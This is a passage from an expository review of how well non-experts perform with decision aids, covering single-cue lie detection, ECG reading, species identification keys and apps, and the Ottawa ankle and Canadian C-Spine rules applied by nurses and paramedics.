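People who try to tell lies from truths are right about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Professionals who do it routinely are not much better, so non-experts have little expert skill to catch up with. Many people rely on uninformative signs, such as whether the speaker looks away. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) told people to consider only how detailed a statement was. Someone who lived through an event can usually describe it more fully than someone who is making it up.

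In two of the nine studies, 338 people read students' accounts of what they had just been doing on campus. Half the accounts were true, and half came from students who had just acted out the theft of an exam paper and were covering it up. Some participants rated how truthful each account was, using any cue they liked. Others rated only how detailed it was, or only how much of it someone could check. The researchers averaged the ratings for each account and chose each study's cut-off between true and false using data from the other study. They classified 50–52% of the accounts correctly using the truthfulness ratings and 65–70% using the ratings of a single cue.

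Those figures overstate how accurate one reader would be, because averaging several people's ratings removes some of their errors, as it did for Goldberg's psychologists. Two later studies in the series measured each person's accuracy separately. People who used detail alone were right 59% and 66% of the time, compared with 54% and 59% for people who had to weigh detail along with three other cues. The best result came from four interviewers who rated 44 people face to face and believed anyone who got 6 or more out of 10 for detail. They correctly judged 91% of the truth-tellers and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall.

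The instruction seems to work because people don't already know which cue to use. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people how liars' statements differ from honest ones; 35% thought liars give less detail and 37% thought they give more. Participants with more correct beliefs about such cues were hardly any better at judging statements afterwards (correlations of 0.12 for true statements and −0.03 for false ones, neither statistically significant). Knowing the cues in general may help less than being told to use one of them, although nobody in that study received such an instruction.

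The single cue looks weaker in later tests. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison between one cue and four with 549 people. Participants given the single cue and an explicit cut-off were right 67% of the time, against 64.2% with four cues. The difference is small and the evidence for it is weak. Without the cut-off, accuracy with the single cue was 62.4%, slightly lower than with four cues. Telling people what to look at may not be enough if they have to choose the cut-off themselves.

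How well the cue works also depends on the kind of story. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) tested it on written stories about real and imagined events in people's lives. Ratings of detail separated true stories from false ones by 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.97 in one of the original studies. People who judged truthfulness directly could not tell them apart. The cue stopped helping once someone rewrote the false stories to sound more truthful.

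Misleading behaviour can also make the rule less effective. In *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024) showed students videos of people lying or telling the truth. When liars and truth-tellers looked away equally often, students who used the detail rule were right 83.5% of the time, compared with 57.1% for unguided students. When the truth-tellers looked away and the liars held the interviewer's gaze, the rule's advantage almost vanished (59.5% against 56.8%). In a repeat with new students, the rule kept a large advantage on the misleading videos (68% against 39.4%), but students who used it were still less accurate on those videos than on the neutral ones.

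In the first of those two experiments, the students applied the cut-off as instructed 97% of the time, so the problem was in how they rated the detail. The speakers' eyes may have swayed their ratings. But the truths and lies were also closer in detail in the misleading set, where the original interviewers had given them average ratings of 6.5 and 4.5, compared with 7 and 3 in the neutral set. With only eight videos in each set, Lob and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

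### Features, resemblance or both

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Each disorder produces its own combination of features on the trace, so a single cue is not enough to read it. Most written aids would have the user list the features before drawing a conclusion, but experienced doctors also recognise a case because it resembles one they have seen. Psychologists at McMaster University in Ontario and their colleagues ran a series of experiments on which method beginners should follow.

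Norman, Brooks and colleagues taught psychology undergraduates to read ECGs. They then had one group list the features before diagnosing, and another settle on a likely diagnosis and look for features to support it. The features-first group got 49.4% right, compared with 61.9% for the diagnosis-first group. The gap was wider, 41.9% against 61.3%, in an experiment where the features-first group had to give up the ECG before making a diagnosis.

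The students who began with features had listed more irrelevant ones, 1.70 per trace against 0.98. Ark (2005), in *The pedagogical value of adopting multifaceted approaches to diagnostic reasoning*, tested whether these irrelevant features lowered accuracy. All 48 of her students listed features first. Those who then went straight to a diagnosis got 38% right, those who ranked the features by how obvious they were got 42%, and those who wrote out arguments for and against each possible diagnosis got 49%. This last group did best even though it had marked more features that weren't there than the first group had. False features seem to reduce accuracy less when people have to test them against particular diagnoses.

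In another experiment, with Lee Brooks and Kevin Eva, Ark told some students to go by features, some to trust their first impression and some to do both. Students who went by features scored 42%, those who trusted their first impression scored 41%, and those who did both scored 56%. Two earlier studies of skin disease, which Ark reviews, used slides to compare the first two methods. Residents and medical students did about equally well overall with either method, but neither study tried the methods together.

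Ark ran a further experiment to test whether the combined instruction had helped students, or whether the single-method instructions had merely stopped them from doing what they would have done anyway. Half the students used whatever method came naturally, and they got 61% right. Ark instructed the other half to choose a diagnosis by its resemblance to earlier traces, but not to "jump the gun", and to check it against the list of features. They got 71% right.

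That ten-point gain came on top of a lesson of at least half an hour, which gave every student four example traces for each disorder. Accuracy was 74% on traces from the lesson but only 53% on new ones. Students who had both the combined instruction and a lesson that set easily confused disorders side by side got 71% of new traces right, while the other three groups got between 44% and 49%. But each group had only about a dozen students, and Ark singled out the best group after seeing the results. No cardiologists read the same traces, so these experiments can't show how much of the gap to experts the instructions closed.

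They do suggest changing the usual design of an aid so that users make a provisional guess and then check it against the features. But guessing from resemblance requires earlier examples to compare with, and a complete beginner has none, unlike Ark's students, who had just studied dozens of traces. Printed examples might partly make up for this, but Ark did not test them as a substitute for the lesson.

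### From test cases to real ones

Verschuere's team and Ark assigned people to their instructions at random, so the instructions probably caused the differences in accuracy. Outside the laboratory, people who choose to use an aid may be more accurate than those who don't simply because they are more careful.

Researchers get this control partly by choosing the cases, which can differ greatly from those a user would meet. Half the pictures in the chick experiment showed males, which is about right for a hatchery. About half the people in the face-to-face lie study were lying, which would be unusual almost anywhere else. If the interviewers' rule were just as accurate for 1,000 travellers, 50 of whom were lying, interviewers using it would catch about 34 liars and wrongly accuse about 86 honest people, so fewer than three in ten of the accused would be guilty. In the study, about 14 of the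 16 people whom the interviewers disbelieved were lying. The study's liars were also students following instructions, with little to lose. Verschuere and colleagues warn that people with more at stake may pad their stories with detail.

The experiments were also short. The chick novices took their second test straight after reading the sheet. Ark retested her students after a week and found no significant drop in accuracy, but they received the same instructions again, and the first test had included the correct answers, which gave them extra training. A user who keeps the sheet at hand doesn't need to remember it, but her performance could still change over months of use. She might become quicker and more accurate, or she might start to skip steps and overrule the sheet when it feels wrong. None of these experiments ran long enough to find out.

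## Field guides and identification keys tested on non-experts

Biologists rely on volunteers for much of their data on where species live. In the United Kingdom, about 70,000 people send in sightings each year, according to Austen and colleagues. Misidentifying a species can do harm, as when hunters in New Zealand shot endangered takahē that they had mistaken for pukeko, a common and destructive bird. Researchers have therefore tested guides and keys on beginners. Some of these tests use live insects or growing plants, which makes them more realistic than most laboratory experiments with written instructions.

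### Elimination and matching

A key works by elimination, and its author has already decided which features matter and in what order to check them. Field guide users instead look for a match, and they largely have to decide for themselves which differences matter, although the captions may point out telling details.

In *Designing online species identification tools for biological recording* (2019), Sharma, Colucci-Gray and colleagues asked 18 master's students to think aloud while naming bumblebees in photographs, to see where beginners go wrong. The students were studying ecology or marine science, but none had experience with bumblebees. They used three tools with the same pictures and descriptions: an ordinary field guide, a key with a fixed order of questions, and an on-screen list of features that they could complete in any order and that greyed out species that no longer fitted.

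When using the guide, the students first matched colours. This worked for a bee with an unusual colour, such as a red tail, but often left many similar candidates. They then tried to keep wings, faces and pollen baskets in mind at once, and lost track. One student noticed dusky wings and rightly suspected a cuckoo bumblebee, but then gave more weight to a yellow band, confused a large face with a long one, and chose the garden bumblebee.

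With the fixed key, the students didn't have to do this juggling, and they answered its early questions about colour well. They had more trouble on the last page, where a few similar species remained and the text described the feature that separated them. Many compared colours again, though colour could no longer help. One student spotted the rows of black hairs described in the text, but kept looking at the pictures and guessed wrong.

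An early mistake in a fixed key is also hard to undo. It rules out the right species, so the user will reach a wrong name however carefully she answers the remaining questions, unless she notices a problem and goes back. She may also get stuck if the photograph doesn't show the feature she needs. Students with the free-order list could skip such a feature or cancel a choice they later doubted.

The free-order list gave the best results on easy photographs, and the fixed key beat the guide on difficult ones. But the students correctly named only 48% of the easy bees and 24% of the difficult ones. The test included only six photographs and 108 answers, so photographs of other bees could well have changed the ranking of the tools.

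### Misreading a single feature

Lobanov, who wrote about keys to beetles, complained that the people who write keys don't need them and the people who need them can't use them. One reason is that a key's author can recognise every feature it mentions. Wäldchen, Wittich and colleagues (2022), in *Towards more effective identification keys*, measured how well other people recognise such features. They showed 484 people photographs of plants and asked each person 25 questions of the kind found in a plant key, such as the shape of a leaf or the edge of a petal. Participants answered by choosing among small drawings with short captions.

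Novices answered 77.9% of the questions correctly, and people with the most botanical experience 82.5%. The difference is small, probably because the researchers chose basic features and illustrated every option. But a user has to get through several questions to reach a name. If each answer had a 77.9% chance of being right, if mistakes were independent and if a single one were fatal, a novice would get through five questions without error only 29% of the time:

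0.779 × 0.779 × 0.779 × 0.779 × 0.779 ≈ 0.29

The experienced group would manage 38%. A user would need about 98% accuracy on each question to answer five in a row correctly 90% of the time.

Real keys can be less fragile than this, because users can backtrack and authors can allow for likely mistakes. Lombard, le Roux and van Wyk (2021), in *Electronic identification keys for species with cryptic morphological characters*, allowed for mistakes in an electronic key to 25 South African species of *Thesium*, a group of plants with tiny flowers that even trained taxonomists confuse. Where a plant fell between two answers, they made the key accept either. They also tested the key on 22 people, from amateur botanists to taxonomists, and revised the questions that caused trouble. For example, users disagreed about how woody a plant was, so the team reduced three categories to two. Most users also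 failed to cut open a flower to reach a structure less than 2 mm long. Rewording the question could not fix that, so the team kept it for specialists and let everyone else skip it.

Participants in Wäldchen's survey were more accurate on flowers (82.5%) than on leaves (76.8%), and less accurate when they had more options. No one answered some of the questions correctly. Standard keys describe the leaf of the white water lily as round, for example, but no participant chose that answer and nearly all chose kidney-shaped. Botanists probably learn from each other that the leaf counts as round, and a beginner can't work out this convention by looking at the leaf.

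Pictures can help when wording causes problems. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a study by Dellinger-Johnston (2015), who built a photographic key to oak leaves, grouping them by how similar botanists and novices thought they looked. People who used it gave 22–30% more correct answers than people who used a traditional key.

### The same guide in different hands

In the Cameroonian trial by Hawthorne and colleagues, residents using field guides named only about half of the flowerless *Cola* trees correctly. Botanists did far better with the same guides, so their advantage must have come from something the guides don't contain, presumably practice in looking closely at leaves.

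The trial was part of a larger project in which 1,095 residents of Ghana, Grenada and Cameroon and 20 botanists tried out drawings, paintings and photographs. The type of picture usually made little difference, although residents of Grenada did worse with drawings. In Cameroon, residents did best with photographs of living plants, whereas the botanists did best with photographs of specimens. Both groups may have preferred what they were used to seeing. The choice of plants probably mattered more than the type of picture, since residents of Ghana and Grenada did much better with other species.

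Users often reported species that were not there (false positives). Matching encourages this mistake because some picture is always the closest, even when none is right. Hawthorne and colleagues advise guide writers to discourage such identifications and to send users to an expert or a herbarium (a collection of dried plants) for difficult groups.

The bumblebee experiment by Austen and colleagues points to a similar bias, with both experts and novices evidently too ready to see a match. The groups were right 61–70% of the time when the two illustrations showed the same species, but only 43–49% of the time when the species were different. Experts did no better than novices overall. The two groups differed clearly on only three of the 20 pairs, and novices did better on one of those.

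The pictures in the matching pairs came from different artists, so part of the difficulty was that two guides can portray the same species differently. The experiment is therefore a poor test of expertise, but it points to a possible problem with guides. People who struggle to match two artists' pictures of the same bee species may struggle just as much to match either picture to a live bee.

### Pamphlets, lessons and feedback

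Ratnieks, Schrell and colleagues (2016), in *Data reliability in citizen science*, tested how much teaching adds to a written aid. They trained 53 people in Sussex for the same length of time in one of three ways: with a one-page colour pamphlet, with the pamphlet and a slide show, or with the pamphlet and teaching in the field. Almost immediately afterwards, the participants sorted live insects on ivy flowers into ten groups. The next year, another 26 volunteers went through the pamphlet and slides three times, with about two minutes of extra video or still pictures, and took a test each time.

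| Group | Correct | Errors per 1,000 insects |
|---|---|---|
| Pamphlet only | 79.1% | 209 |
| Pamphlet and slides | 85.6% | 144 |
| Pamphlet and field teaching | 94.3% | 57 |
| Second year, first session | 88.6% | 114 |
| Second year, second session | 91.3% | 87 |
| Second year, third session | 97.5% | 25 |
| Six experts | 99.8% | 2 |

People with only the pamphlet scored 79.1% and experts scored 99.8%, so the pamphlet group made about a hundred times as many mistakes. Even after field teaching, volunteers made nearly 30 times as many mistakes as the experts. These ratios are rough, because the experts made so few errors that one or two more would change them a lot. Nobody took the test without training, so it is unknown how much of the gap the training closed.

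The most common mistake was to confuse honey bees and wasps with the hover flies that mimic them. If more flies are mistaken for honey bees than the reverse, a honey bee count based on these identifications would be too high as well as noisy. Ratnieks and colleagues conclude that two or three remote sessions can be as good as one session of teaching in the field. Practice on the earlier tests may also have raised the later scores.

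Video also did well in a trial with invasive plants. In *Lights, Camera…Citizen Science* (Starr, Schweik and colleagues, 2014), volunteers in Massachusetts looked for five species and reported them through a phone app. Everyone had text and pictures in the app, some also had training videos, and others had the videos and an in-person lesson. The researchers confirmed 81% of reports from volunteers with only text and pictures, and 92% from each of the other groups. Among beginners, the typical volunteer with only text and pictures was right about two thirds of the time, while the typical volunteer in either of the other groups made no mistakes.

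Those scores cover only the plants that volunteers chose to report, so plants they missed or left out did not lower the scores. More people dropped out of the group that had to attend a lesson, leaving 19 volunteers compared with 33 in the text group. Those who stayed may have been keener. Exotic honeysuckles remained difficult with any training. Reports of them were right 46% of the time with text and pictures, 60% with video and 57% with a lesson.

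A printed guide, unlike a teacher, cannot respond to a user's mistakes. BeeWatch, a British website where volunteers submit photographs of bumblebees, tried to provide some of this feedback in writing. In *The role of automated feedback in training and retaining biological recorders* (van der Wal, Sharma and colleagues, 2016), 48 biology students used a two-page guide to name the bees in 20 photographs. All of them learned the correct name after each answer. Some also received a short computer-generated text that listed the body parts that matched between the species they had named and the correct one, then explained how the two species differed.

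By the end of the session, the students who received explanations were almost 20 percentage points more accurate than the others. In a five-week trial with 74 students, the difference reached 12 points, though the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.07, so chance alone would produce a trend this strong about 7% of the time). Of the students who received explanations, 58% gave up, compared with 72% of the others. In both trials, the students who received explanations approached the accuracy of the average BeeWatch user, who is an amateur. The program could explain a mistake only because an expert had already identified the bee in the photograph, so it could train people but could not have helped someone with a bee that nobody had identified.

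### How two biologists built and tested a chipmunk key

Most people who write identification keys never measure how often users get the wrong answer. McKibben and Frey (2021) did in *Linking camera‐trap data to taxonomy*. They needed to tell apart two very similar chipmunks that automatic cameras photograph in the mountains of southern New Mexico. The gray-footed chipmunk is common there, while the Peñasco least chipmunk is endangered in the state.

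McKibben and Frey began with museum specimens whose species was already certain from skull and other measurements. They found 17 fur features that seemed to differ between the species and wrote a first version of the key. An assistant then photographed 28 specimens of each species from three sides with the type of camera used in the field, cut each photograph into three, and shuffled the 504 fragments. McKibben and Frey separately examined every fragment, judging each feature they could see and then naming the species.

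They got 90.7% of the fragments right. More usefully, they could now calculate how often misreading a particular feature coincided with naming the wrong species. The underside of the tail had often misled them, so they dropped that feature. They had disagreed about the belly and the underside of the back leg, so they rewrote those descriptions. The final version also had side-by-side photographs of the two species, with marks on the features to compare.

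The participants were wildlife students and field technicians who knew nothing about identifying chipmunks. Nineteen used the best existing material: a popular field guide and scientific descriptions of the two species, in which the researchers had highlighted the relevant passages. Fifteen used the new key. Everyone identified 20 specimens, each shown from three sides, and rated their confidence in every answer. Those who used the key then trained by identifying the 504 fragments and 168 larger pictures, checking their answers after each set, and took another test.

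| Confidence | Existing guides | New key | New key after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 63.3% | 92.0% |
| Not very confident | 68.8% | 89.7% | 96.3% |
| Somewhat confident | 86.1% | 96.1% | 96.9% |
| Very confident | 91.2% | 100% | 100% |
| All answers | 78.2% | 93.0% | 98.8% |
| Agreement between users (kappa) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The new key cut the error rate by about two thirds, from 21.8% with the existing guides to 7%. A person guessing between the two species would be right half the time, so the existing guides' 78.2% accuracy was not a good score.

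Users of the key were also right every time they felt very confident, whereas people with the existing guides were wrong on 9% of such answers. (The 88.9% in the top row comes from only eight answers and means little.) Someone who collects identifications could therefore keep the very confident answers and discard the rest. Users were very confident in about a third of their answers before training and nearly two thirds afterwards.

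The 98.8% accuracy after training probably overstates how accurately users would identify chipmunks they had never seen. The last test had 56 specimens, the same number that the assistant had photographed for the training pictures, so the trainees had most likely practised on the same animals. No experts took the tests. McKibben and Frey cite a study in which experts correctly named only 44.5% of small and medium-sized mammals in photographs from places where similar species lived together, but that task involved other animals.

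In a harder test in the mountains, trained users looked at 15,847 photographs of wild chipmunks. McKibben and Frey accepted an identification only if every user agreed on it and felt very confident, and 7,300 photographs (46%) qualified. The species identified this way matched those caught in live traps at eight of the nine sites. At the ninth, the traps caught one chipmunk and the cameras recorded none. The non-experts were highly reliable partly because more than half the photographs were left unidentified. That is acceptable when a camera takes ten pictures per visit, but it would not be if every case needed an answer.

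Writing the key, training the users and testing them took more than 195 hours for two species. That much work could be worthwhile for an endangered animal, but is hard to justify for the thousands of species in a national flora.

### Recognition by overall impression

Experienced naturalists often name a bird or plant at once, without checking its individual features. They recognize it by its overall look, which they call its "jizz" and some botanists call general impression, size and shape. Lombard and colleagues say that two species of *Thesium* may differ in only one or two obscure features and still look clearly different as whole plants. They found this difference hard to describe, so they added photographs of entire plants to their key, which users can consult when the questions have narrowed the choice to a few species.

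Experts' impressions are less reliable than their confidence suggests, at least from photographs, although keys will leave out something important if experts depend on an impression that they can't describe. In *Species identification by conservation practitioners using online images*, Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2018) asked 17 people licensed to survey the protected great crested newt to sort 80 photographs of four newt species. They had 14 years of experience on average, and all rated their own ability as good or very good. Their average score was 82.7%, but individual scores ranged from 43.8% to 93.8%, and neither self-rating nor years of experience reliably predicted them. Getting a licence had required a reference from another licence holder but no identification test.

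The surveyors recognised 96% of the great crested newts but only 69% of the palmate newts, and mistook nearly a quarter of the palmate newts for smooth newts. All 17 surveyors identified one great crested newt from its head alone. Austen and colleagues think they probably recognised it by its warty skin, which would mean they relied on a feature that a guide can easily mention rather than on an overall impression. This explanation fits Horsey's argument that expert chick sexers respond to particular features without being aware of it.

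Surveyors also have less information from a photograph than they would at a pond. They can't turn the animal over, for instance, and average accuracy was highest for pictures that showed a newt's belly. Some surveyors said that a picture was no substitute for handling the newt. The photographs' species labels came from websites, so a few answers marked wrong may have been right.

Some evidence suggests that field experience adds something that books do not. In their earlier bumblebee paper, Austen and colleagues describe a study of experts who identified dinoflagellates, a group of microscopic plankton. Those who had learned in the field were 97% consistent in their decisions, compared with 75% for those who had learned from books. However, the field-trained experts were also consistent in their mistakes, so their consistency does not show that they were accurate.

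### Guides and apps

Phone apps can now name a plant from a photograph. The app both reads the plant's features and combines them into an identification, so the user doesn't need to recognise details such as petal edges. Hart, Bosley and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the accuracy of free automated plant identification applications*, tested five free apps on 857 photographs that professionals had already identified. The first suggestion was right 69% of the time, and the right name was among the first five 85% of the time. Campbell, Peacock and Bacon (2023), in *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications*, tested six apps on 38 species, and even the better ones did not exceed about 88% accuracy.

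*Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys* (2026) reports a harder test, using 5,291 photographs of 119 species from small plots of grassland and forest in Alberta. Many of the plants lacked the features that make identification easy. Flora Incognita named 79.2% correctly and iNaturalist 66.5%. According to the paper, experts in such surveys are usually 90–95% accurate, and neither app reached that range for any group of plants.

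These studies tested the apps on photographs, so they provide little evidence of how accurately a beginner would identify plants with one. A beginner might do worse than the app by taking poorer pictures, or better by choosing well among its suggestions. In Hart's test, a user who always picked the right name when it was among the app's five suggestions would have raised accuracy from 69% to 85%. To do so, she would have to compare her plant with pictures of similar species, the same matching task that people find difficult with a field guide.

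Lombard and colleagues describe a direct comparison of guide books with an app. The app was an electronic key, so its users still had to read the plants' features themselves. People identified British wild flowers more accurately with the app than with a book, but were less accurate with it on trees in winter. The books had fewer trees to look through, and the app's users had to judge subtle features such as the colour of buds.

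Some plants that are hard for people to identify are also hard for image-recognition apps. Campbell and colleagues found that apps identified flowers better than leaves. In Alberta, photographs that showed flowers or other reproductive parts raised accuracy on grasses and similar plants by 8.9 percentage points in Flora Incognita and 17.1 in iNaturalist. If a guide doesn't help a beginner identify a tree without flowers, an app may therefore be less reliable for that tree too.

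## Clinical decision rules used by physicians, nurses, paramedics and patients

Most people who go to an emergency department with a twisted ankle or a sore neck after a car crash have no fracture. Doctors used to X-ray most of them anyway, because a missed fracture can be serious. In the 1990s researchers in Ottawa began writing short rules for deciding who could safely skip an X-ray. They wrote these rules for physicians, but nurses, paramedics and patients have since tried them too, so we can see how much the results depend on the user.

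### The ankle rules and the neck rule

The Ottawa ankle rules come down to five checks, which Blackham, Claridge and Benger (2008), in *Can patients apply the Ottawa ankle rules to themselves?*, turned into a picture questionnaire. A patient with pain around the ankle or the middle of the foot needs an X-ray if any of these is true:

- He could not take four steps just after the injury and still can't in the emergency department.
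- It hurts when someone presses the bony knob on the outside of the ankle (the lateral malleolus).
- It hurts when someone presses the knob on the inside (the medial malleolus).
- It hurts at the navicular, a bone on the inner side of the foot.
- It hurts at the base of the fifth metatarsal, on the outer edge of the foot.

The examiner has to press the back edge or the tip of the bony knobs on either side of the ankle, because the ligaments in front of them are sore after an ordinary sprain.

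The Canadian C-Spine Rule is for injuries to the cervical spine, the part of the backbone in the neck. Ambulance crews have traditionally put a stiff collar on anyone who might have such an injury, and the rule helps to decide who needs the collar and an X-ray or scan. It has three steps:

1. Look for a high-risk factor: age 65 or over, a dangerous accident (such as a fall from a height of three feet), or tingling in the arms or legs. A patient with any of these needs imaging.
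2. Otherwise, look for a sign that it is safe to test the neck. The patient may have been in a simple rear-end collision, be sitting up, have walked at some point since the accident, have felt no neck pain at first, or have no tenderness along the middle of the neck. Without any of these signs, he needs imaging.
3. Ask him to turn his head 45 degrees to the left and to the right. If he can do both, the collar can come off.

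Under the rule, a 30-year-old who walked away from a rear-end collision and can turn her head both ways needs no imaging, but a 70-year-old who slipped on ice does, even if she feels well. The rule applies only to alert, stable patients, so users must also recognise when not to use it.

### How researchers make and test a rule

To build a rule, researchers list findings that might predict an injury, and clinicians record these for hundreds or thousands of patients, ideally before anyone knows who has a fracture. The researchers usually drop findings on which two examiners often disagree. They then use a statistical method to pick a few findings that together separate injured from uninjured people. Of the 25 rules in the review by Sanders and colleagues, 16 came from logistic regression, which gives each finding a weight. Three came from recursive partitioning, which splits patients into smaller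 and smaller groups, one finding at a time. Recursive partitioning is useful when the aim is to miss no injuries, because researchers can keep splitting until one group contains no injured patients and then describe that group in a few questions.

A group with no injuries in one set of patients may include some in the next, so researchers have to validate the rule on new patients, then put it into use and see whether care changes. (The chick-sexing sheet was never validated this way.) The Ottawa knee rule, a relative of the ankle rules, went through all three stages quickly. According to Sims, Chau and Davies (2020), in *Validation of the Ottawa knee rule in adults*, its developers published it in 1995, validated it in 1996 and reported in 1997 that using it had cut knee X-rays by 26%.

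*A matched-pair cluster design study protocol to evaluate implementation* (Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2007) sets out the plan for the neck rule's third stage, a trial comparing whole hospitals. Physicians at 12 hospitals took part and safely reduced their use of imaging. Including later work with nurses and paramedics, researchers have studied the rule in more than 40,000 patients.

### Why the rules allow so many false alarms

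Both rules have near-perfect sensitivity, but many of the people flagged for imaging are uninjured. Feller, Wingbermühle and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic prediction models for spinal fractures in individuals with spinal pain*, pooled ten studies in which medical staff applied the neck rule to a total of 35,544 patients. Sensitivity was 99.9% and specificity only 18.8%, so about four in five uninjured people would still have had imaging. Feller and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, and specificity varied so much between studies that the true average could plausibly be from 6% to 44%.

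The rule's designers accepted unnecessary X-rays because missing a broken neck is much more dangerous. Someone who gets an unnecessary X-ray loses a few hours and receives a little radiation, but the X-ray then shows that the neck isn't broken. If the rule wrongly clears someone with a broken neck, there may be no further check before the patient goes home.

Suppose a more relaxed rule had 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Canadian emergency departments see about 185,000 alert, stable patients a year who might have a neck injury, and 0.9% of them have a fracture. The relaxed rule would spare most patients without a fracture an X-ray, but it would miss about 167 fractures a year.

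A rule of this kind is useful only if it also clears a fair number of people, since X-raying everyone would catch the fractures without a rule. Even a specificity of 40% is an improvement, because it spares 40% of people without fractures an X-ray.

### Rules against physicians' own judgment

In 36 of the 46 comparisons that Sanders and colleagues collected, the rule and the clinicians missed a similar proportion of diagnoses. The rule missed more in eight and fewer in two, but it did not clear more people in either of those two. Its best results were in nine of the 36 similar comparisons, where it cleared more people than the clinicians did.

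These rules have a weaker record than the formulas in the research that Meehl began, perhaps because these clinicians could examine the patient instead of relying on a list of scores. Sanders and colleagues think the differences between clinicians and rules mostly reflect where each set the threshold. In one study of 607 patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung, clinicians caught 54% of the clots and correctly cleared 76% of the other patients. A points rule called the Wells score caught 79% and cleared 57% at a low cut-off. At a higher cut-off it caught 59% and cleared 78%, close to the clinicians' results.

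Three of the 31 studies tested the Ottawa ankle rules:

| Patients | Fractures | Clinicians' sensitivity | Rules' sensitivity | Clinicians' specificity | Rules' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 647 adults | 41 | 98% | 98% | 66% | 26% |
| 80 children | 17 | 65% | 100% | 76% | 30% |
| 18 adults | 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |

In the largest study, the clinicians found as many fractures as the rules did and would have ordered far fewer X-rays. They probably knew that every patient would get an X-ray regardless of their answers, so they could judge one unnecessary without putting the patient at risk. That should have made them miss more fractures, but it didn't. As in many of the reviewed studies, they had also filled in a form listing particular findings, which may have made them more accurate than usual. In the study of children, the clinicians missed about a third of the fractures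 and the rules missed none.

The evidence has serious weaknesses. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to be at high or unclear risk of bias on at least two of the points they checked. Researchers often worked out the rule's answer afterwards, when they may already have known the diagnosis, which would favour the rule. Many studies also left some patients out of the analysis.

Fifteen of the studies did not report how experienced the clinicians were. Of the rest, ten mixed levels of experience, three used only specialists and three used only junior staff. A rule that only matches junior doctors has not reached expert accuracy, and about half of these studies don't give enough information to tell whether the rule was compared with junior doctors or experts.

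### Nurses with two hours' training

Triage nurses are often the first to see patients who arrive in a neck collar, but they don't normally decide whether a neck injury can be ruled out. Researchers gave 191 triage nurses in six Canadian emergency departments two hours of training in the C-Spine Rule. Over three years, the nurses applied it to 3,633 patients, 42 of whom had an important neck injury. The nurses checked for tenderness, tested how far patients could turn their heads, put the collars back on and filled in a form.

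The rule's sensitivity was 100% when the investigators applied it to these patients and 90.2% when the nurses did. Specificity was almost identical, at 43.4% for the investigators and 43.9% for the nurses, so the nurses had not simply been more willing to clear people.

The difference in sensitivity came entirely from four injured patients whom nurses cleared early in the study. All four had clear high-risk factors, so the rule required imaging at its first step, before any examination of the neck. The investigators appear to have worked from the nurses' own forms. If so, the nurses had recorded the information needed to apply the rule but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

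This suggests that combining the cues caused more trouble than reading them. Feeling for tenderness takes some skill, but two observers who assessed the same 498 patients agreed well (kappa 0.78). Combining the cues takes no medical skill, but someone still has to do it for every patient, including the one who looks fine and arrives during a busy shift. A form or computer program that worked out the answer from the nurse's entries could have prevented these four errors, though it would not have helped a nurse who misjudged the tenderness.

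The nurses missed no further injuries after the researchers retrained them. Retraining probably helped, but the nurses were also gaining practice. At most 38 injured patients can have arrived afterwards, too few to rule out a true miss rate as high as about one in 13.

### Nurses who could remove the collar

In *A Multicenter Program to Implement the Canadian C-Spine Rule*, Stiell, Clement and colleagues (2018) then let nurses at nine Ontario hospitals use the rule to remove neck collars without waiting for a physician. To qualify, each nurse had a lecture, a video, a quiz and practice on simulated patients, and then had to assess ten real patients accurately, with a second observer checking three of those assessments.

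These 180 certified nurses assessed 1,408 patients and missed none of the 16 who had important neck injuries. This is reassuring, but with only 16 injuries the true miss rate could still be as high as one in six. The result also covers only nurses who finished the course. The training phase involved 312 nurses, but some never completed their ten assessments, and one hospital withdrew because of problems with compliance.

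Of the 806 patients who arrived by ambulance in a collar, 47.8% didn't need it under the rule, and the nurses removed it from 41.1%. They left it on about one in seven of the patients who didn't need it. Of the 510 patients who came in without an ambulance, 45.3% needed a collar under the rule, but only 36.1% got one. In both groups the nurses tended to leave patients as they had arrived, rather than err on the side of caution.

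Patients whose collars came off went home about an hour sooner than the others. They were at lower risk, so some of that gain would have happened anyway. The study shows that nurses with the rule and supervised practice could safely make a decision that had previously waited for a doctor. Stiell and colleagues did not compare the nurses with physicians, so the study cannot show whether the nurses reached expert accuracy.

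### Paramedics

Paramedics see patients even earlier, and in Ontario they had to immobilise anyone who might have a neck injury. The Ottawa Hospital's *Does this backboard look comfortable to you?* describes a man who could walk but couldn't remember whether he had fallen, so the crew strapped him to a board and carried him at an angle up narrow basement stairs.

Researchers adapted the neck rule for use outside hospital. *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule by paramedics* (2017) describes a version with the same three high-risk criteria but four low-risk criteria instead of five. In a first study, paramedics applied the rule and still immobilised everyone. Ottawa's paramedics then used it in earnest between 2010 and 2015, leaving the collar and board off patients whom it cleared. UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching site for emergency doctors at the University of Maryland, gives the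 results of that second study. They appear here beside those of the first nurse study:

| Users of the neck rule | Patients | Important injuries | Users' sensitivity | Investigators' sensitivity | Users' specificity | Investigators' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, two hours' training | 3,633 | 42 | 90.2% | 100% | 43.9% | 43.4% |
| Paramedics, first study | 1,949 | 12 | 100% | 100% | 38% | 43% |
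| Paramedics in Ottawa | 4,021 | 11 | 90.9% | 90.9% | 66.5% | 68.2% |

The nurses and the Ottawa paramedics had almost the same sensitivity, but for different reasons. The nurses cleared four people whom the rule would have caught. The paramedics missed one of 11 injuries, and the investigators caught no more when they applied the rule themselves. More training in combining the criteria would therefore not have helped the paramedics. Either the rule does not cover that kind of patient, or someone recorded a finding wrongly.

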